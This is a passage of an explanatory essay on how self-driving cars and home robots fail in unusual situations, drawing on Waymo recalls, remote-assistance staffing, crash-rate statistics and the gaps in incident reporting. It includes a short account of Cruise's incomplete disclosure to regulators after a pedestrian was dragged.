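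CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* includes an account from Elliot Slade, a passenger whose Waymo drove through a construction zone in May. He described signs, lights and police in the distance, but recalled that the car sped up.

By the end of June, Waymo had updated 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, prioritised them more appropriately and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. It then resumed motorway service.

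The incidents resumed too. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car website's summary of a later filing, lists eight cases of Waymo cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's motorways. It cited three cars that had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame and one that had tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo also stopped motorway service in other states and issued another recall, but it had not finished a remedy by late November.

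According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars had stopped or were stopping for a school bus when they set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo finished updating the fleet to fix this in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

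A separate recall in November 2026 concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a Waymo that followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, and then had a collision. According to AutoSpies, the officer had told the car to stop, but it moved off once passing traffic blocked its view. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

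Like the two earlier crashes, this mistake apparently involved software that stopped using information it already had. Uber's software discarded its record of a woman's movements each time her label changed, and Cruise's lost track of someone it had just been following. Waymo's car apparently stopped taking an instruction into account when it could no longer see who had given it. A novelty score based on a single camera image could not have caught any of these errors, because the unusual event was in the past and an empty junction looks normal. A dishwasher robot would have the same problem if it saw a hearing aid drop into a mug, then turned the mug so that the camera could no longer see inside.

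Construction zones and school buses are also foreseeable. Waymo's engineers knew about both and had written or trained some response to them, but the cars failed on particular arrangements of cones, signs, lights and vehicles. These recalls therefore give limited support to the claim that robots handle only what their makers foresaw. They show that a robot can fail on some examples of a kind of situation its makers did foresee.

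### Calling a person

When a car cannot work out what to do, a remote worker may be able to help, but only if the car sends a request or someone happens to be watching.

Nobody was continuously watching the Cruise car. After the impact, it sent a three-second video of the collision to a centre in Arizona, and staff connected to it within about five seconds. One remembered seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet, and another remembered that the car was already pulling over. The software moved the car without waiting for staff, and Koopman argues that it should have needed their approval first.

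The Zoox car stopped before a person guided it back, which was a better order of events. In a third case, the flooded Waymo, the software had identified the danger, which was reason to stop and request help, but the car kept driving. Even with remote assistance, a robot must therefore detect a problem itself, recognise that it warrants a call for help and find a safe way to wait.

It is much harder to find out how often cars make such calls than how often they crash. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) introduces an annual report on companies testing self-driving cars, which covers their test mileage and the occasions when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. Test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Nearly half of those miles were driverless, according to a California State Assembly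 briefing. Driverless cars have no safety driver, so their requests to remote workers are different events from the takeovers in that report.

Even a low rate of calls can become unmanageable if many cars need help at once. CBS News reports that Waymo's robotaxis shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. A power cut puts out the traffic lights at many junctions, so cars across a district face the same unexpected situation within minutes.

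Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, about as many as Waymo runs in Los Angeles. Each car calls for help once every five hours, and each call takes 90 seconds. That makes 200 calls an hour, enough to keep five people busy. During a power cut, each car calls once every six minutes, which makes 10,000 calls an hour and would occupy 250 people. If 20 are on duty, they can answer 800 calls an hour, or 8 per cent, and the remaining cars wait in the road.

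These numbers are invented, but the problem does not depend on them. A company that staffs its centre for the average day assumes that its cars will need help independently of one another, but a power cut, a flood or a fireworks display makes many of them need it at once. One solution is to give the car a response that needs no approval, such as treating a dark traffic light as a stop sign. This requires someone to foresee the situation, which is easy for power cuts but may not be for the next event that affects many cars.

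### Robots with a person at the controls

People also operate some humanoid and home robots remotely, either for a whole task or when the robot gets stuck. This makes a video of one emptying a dishwasher hard to interpret. If a person was steering, the video is mainly evidence about the arms, hands and cameras rather than the software. If the robot worked alone except for two moments when someone stepped in to remove an awkward object, and the editor cut those moments, the video leaves out the situations the robot couldn't handle.

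Such demonstrations would be comparable if each report gave the share of working time in which a person controls the robot and the number of interventions per hour. One can be high while the other is low. A robot that a person steers continuously for ten minutes has only one intervention, while a robot that asks twenty short questions in that time has twenty but may have done nearly all the work itself.

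It also matters whether the robot or a worker starts the intervention. If the robot asks for help, it has detected a problem. If a worker watching the video interrupts, the robot may have detected nothing, and it would have carried on if the worker had been looking after another machine. Combining the two in one count credits the robot with problems that the worker noticed. The robots that Ren and colleagues tested requested help themselves.

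Occasional robot failures are easier to handle in a factory than in a home. When the robot that handles car parts for Mercedes-Benz fails, workers are likely to be nearby. A kitchen robot with the same failure rate would need help two or three times a day. If a remote worker takes five minutes to sort out each failure, that is about 12 minutes per home per day, so one person working an eight-hour shift could look after at most 40 homes. The real number would be smaller, because most families load the dishwasher at about the same time in the evening.

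Even then, the worker would hear only about the failures that the robot detected. The robot would not call if, for example, it put a mug on the rack without noticing a hearing aid inside.

### Safer on average

These records don't show that self-driving cars are more dangerous than human drivers. In 2024, after more than 10 million driverless miles, Waymo reported that its own research had found its cars had significantly fewer injury-causing and police-reported crashes than human drivers in the same cities. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, but that the rate per million miles has been falling. The rate is the better measure of safety because it accounts for distance.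 A fleet that has three times as many crashes while driving four times as far has 25 per cent fewer crashes per mile.

An average can still hide poor performance in unusual situations, simply because they are rare. Here is an invented comparison over a million miles, of which 100 involve something unusual:

| | Crashes by people | Crashes by robots |
|---|---|---|
| 999,900 ordinary miles | 4.0 | 1.0 |
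| 100 unusual miles | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.1 | 2.0 |

The robots have about half as many crashes overall as human drivers, but they are ten times as dangerous when something unusual happens. A taxi passenger should therefore prefer the robot, while a firefighter, who often works where something unusual has happened, might reasonably prefer the human driver.

Crash rates also leave out failures that end without a collision. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in autumn 2026, so they do not raise its crash rate, even though California's regulator described the cars as an "imminent hazard". Passing a stopped school bus without hitting anything does not raise the rate either.

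A fair comparison also requires the same roads, weather and types of crash. When Waymo keeps its cars off roads that may flood, its crash rate can improve even though its software has not, while the human average still includes people who drive in the storm. People also leave many minor collisions unreported, which makes human drivers look safer in comparisons that include small crashes, so there is good reason to focus on injuries and police-recorded crashes.

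It takes a long time for crash statistics to show how often the rarest events happen. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations. It estimated that the same fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles when the crash happened. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is between about 5 and 39 per cent. Cruise may have been unlucky, or the fault may have been more common than it calculated.

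To show with 95 per cent confidence that an event happens less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without the event occurring. Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles from 2023 onwards, according to the California State Assembly's briefing. The company also keeps changing its software, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. Simulations and staged tests can fill some of the gap, but people have to choose which situations to include.

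### Surprises that leave no record

A more basic limitation of recalls and crash reports is that they rarely include the strange situations a car handles correctly, because the car usually drives on and nobody files a report. Waymo's cars may have avoided thousands of oddly loaded lorries, escaped dogs and fallen ladders for every towed pickup they hit.

The eleven closed-lane incidents do not show how often Waymo's cars fail at closed lanes, because the reports leave out how many closures the cars encountered in that period. If they encountered 110, they failed at one in ten, which would be terrible. If they encountered 110,000, they failed at one in 10,000. Incident reports contain information mainly about how often failures involve something unusual, which is different from how often something unusual leads to a failure.

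The omission can also make the robot look more reliable than it is. A car may fail to detect a child behind a parked van but pass safely because the child stays on the pavement. That failure leaves no more trace than a success does. Similarly, a kitchen robot that never looks inside mugs will appear faultless for months if the family leaves nothing in them.

Records also depend on what companies disclose. Cruise's press release on the night of the San Francisco crash did not mention that the car had dragged the woman, because its drafters did not yet know. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew, including some who briefed officials that day. They played, or tried to play, a video for regulators but did not mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly. The video for journalists ended before the dragging,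 and Cruise did not correct the account it had given them. The law firm that investigated for Cruise found no proof that Cruise employees had intended to mislead regulators, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks after the crash.

Companies can measure how well their robots handle surprises much better than outsiders can, because they also have the recordings of uneventful journeys. Cruise searched such recordings for its estimate, and Zoox searched its own for other encounters with smoke. A company could have people mark everything unusual in a random sample of ordinary journeys, then count how many of those things the car noticed and handled well. The work would be slow. If one minute of driving in 10,000 contains something unusual, reviewers would have to watch 500 hours of video to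 find about three examples.

Choosing recordings by the robot's own alarms would be quicker but would leave out everything the robot missed. A second, independent source can partly correct for this. Suppose a kitchen robot reports 40 mugs with something inside over a year. The family, checking mugs without knowing the robot's reports, finds 20, of which the robot also reported 16. The robot's detection rate is therefore about 80 per cent, and if the 40 mugs it reported are 80 per cent of the total, the true total is probably about 50. This method overestimates the detection rate if the family and the robot tend to notice the same obvious things, such as spoons, and both overlook a small hearing aid.

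Engineers can also create unexpected situations on purpose. If they secretly put objects in 100 mugs and the robot stops for 83, they have measured a detection rate without waiting for an accident, and they also know about the 17 misses. DARPA's testers did something similar when they secretly changed the rules of Monopoly. The rate applies only to objects like the ones the engineers used, so it is better if someone else chooses them.
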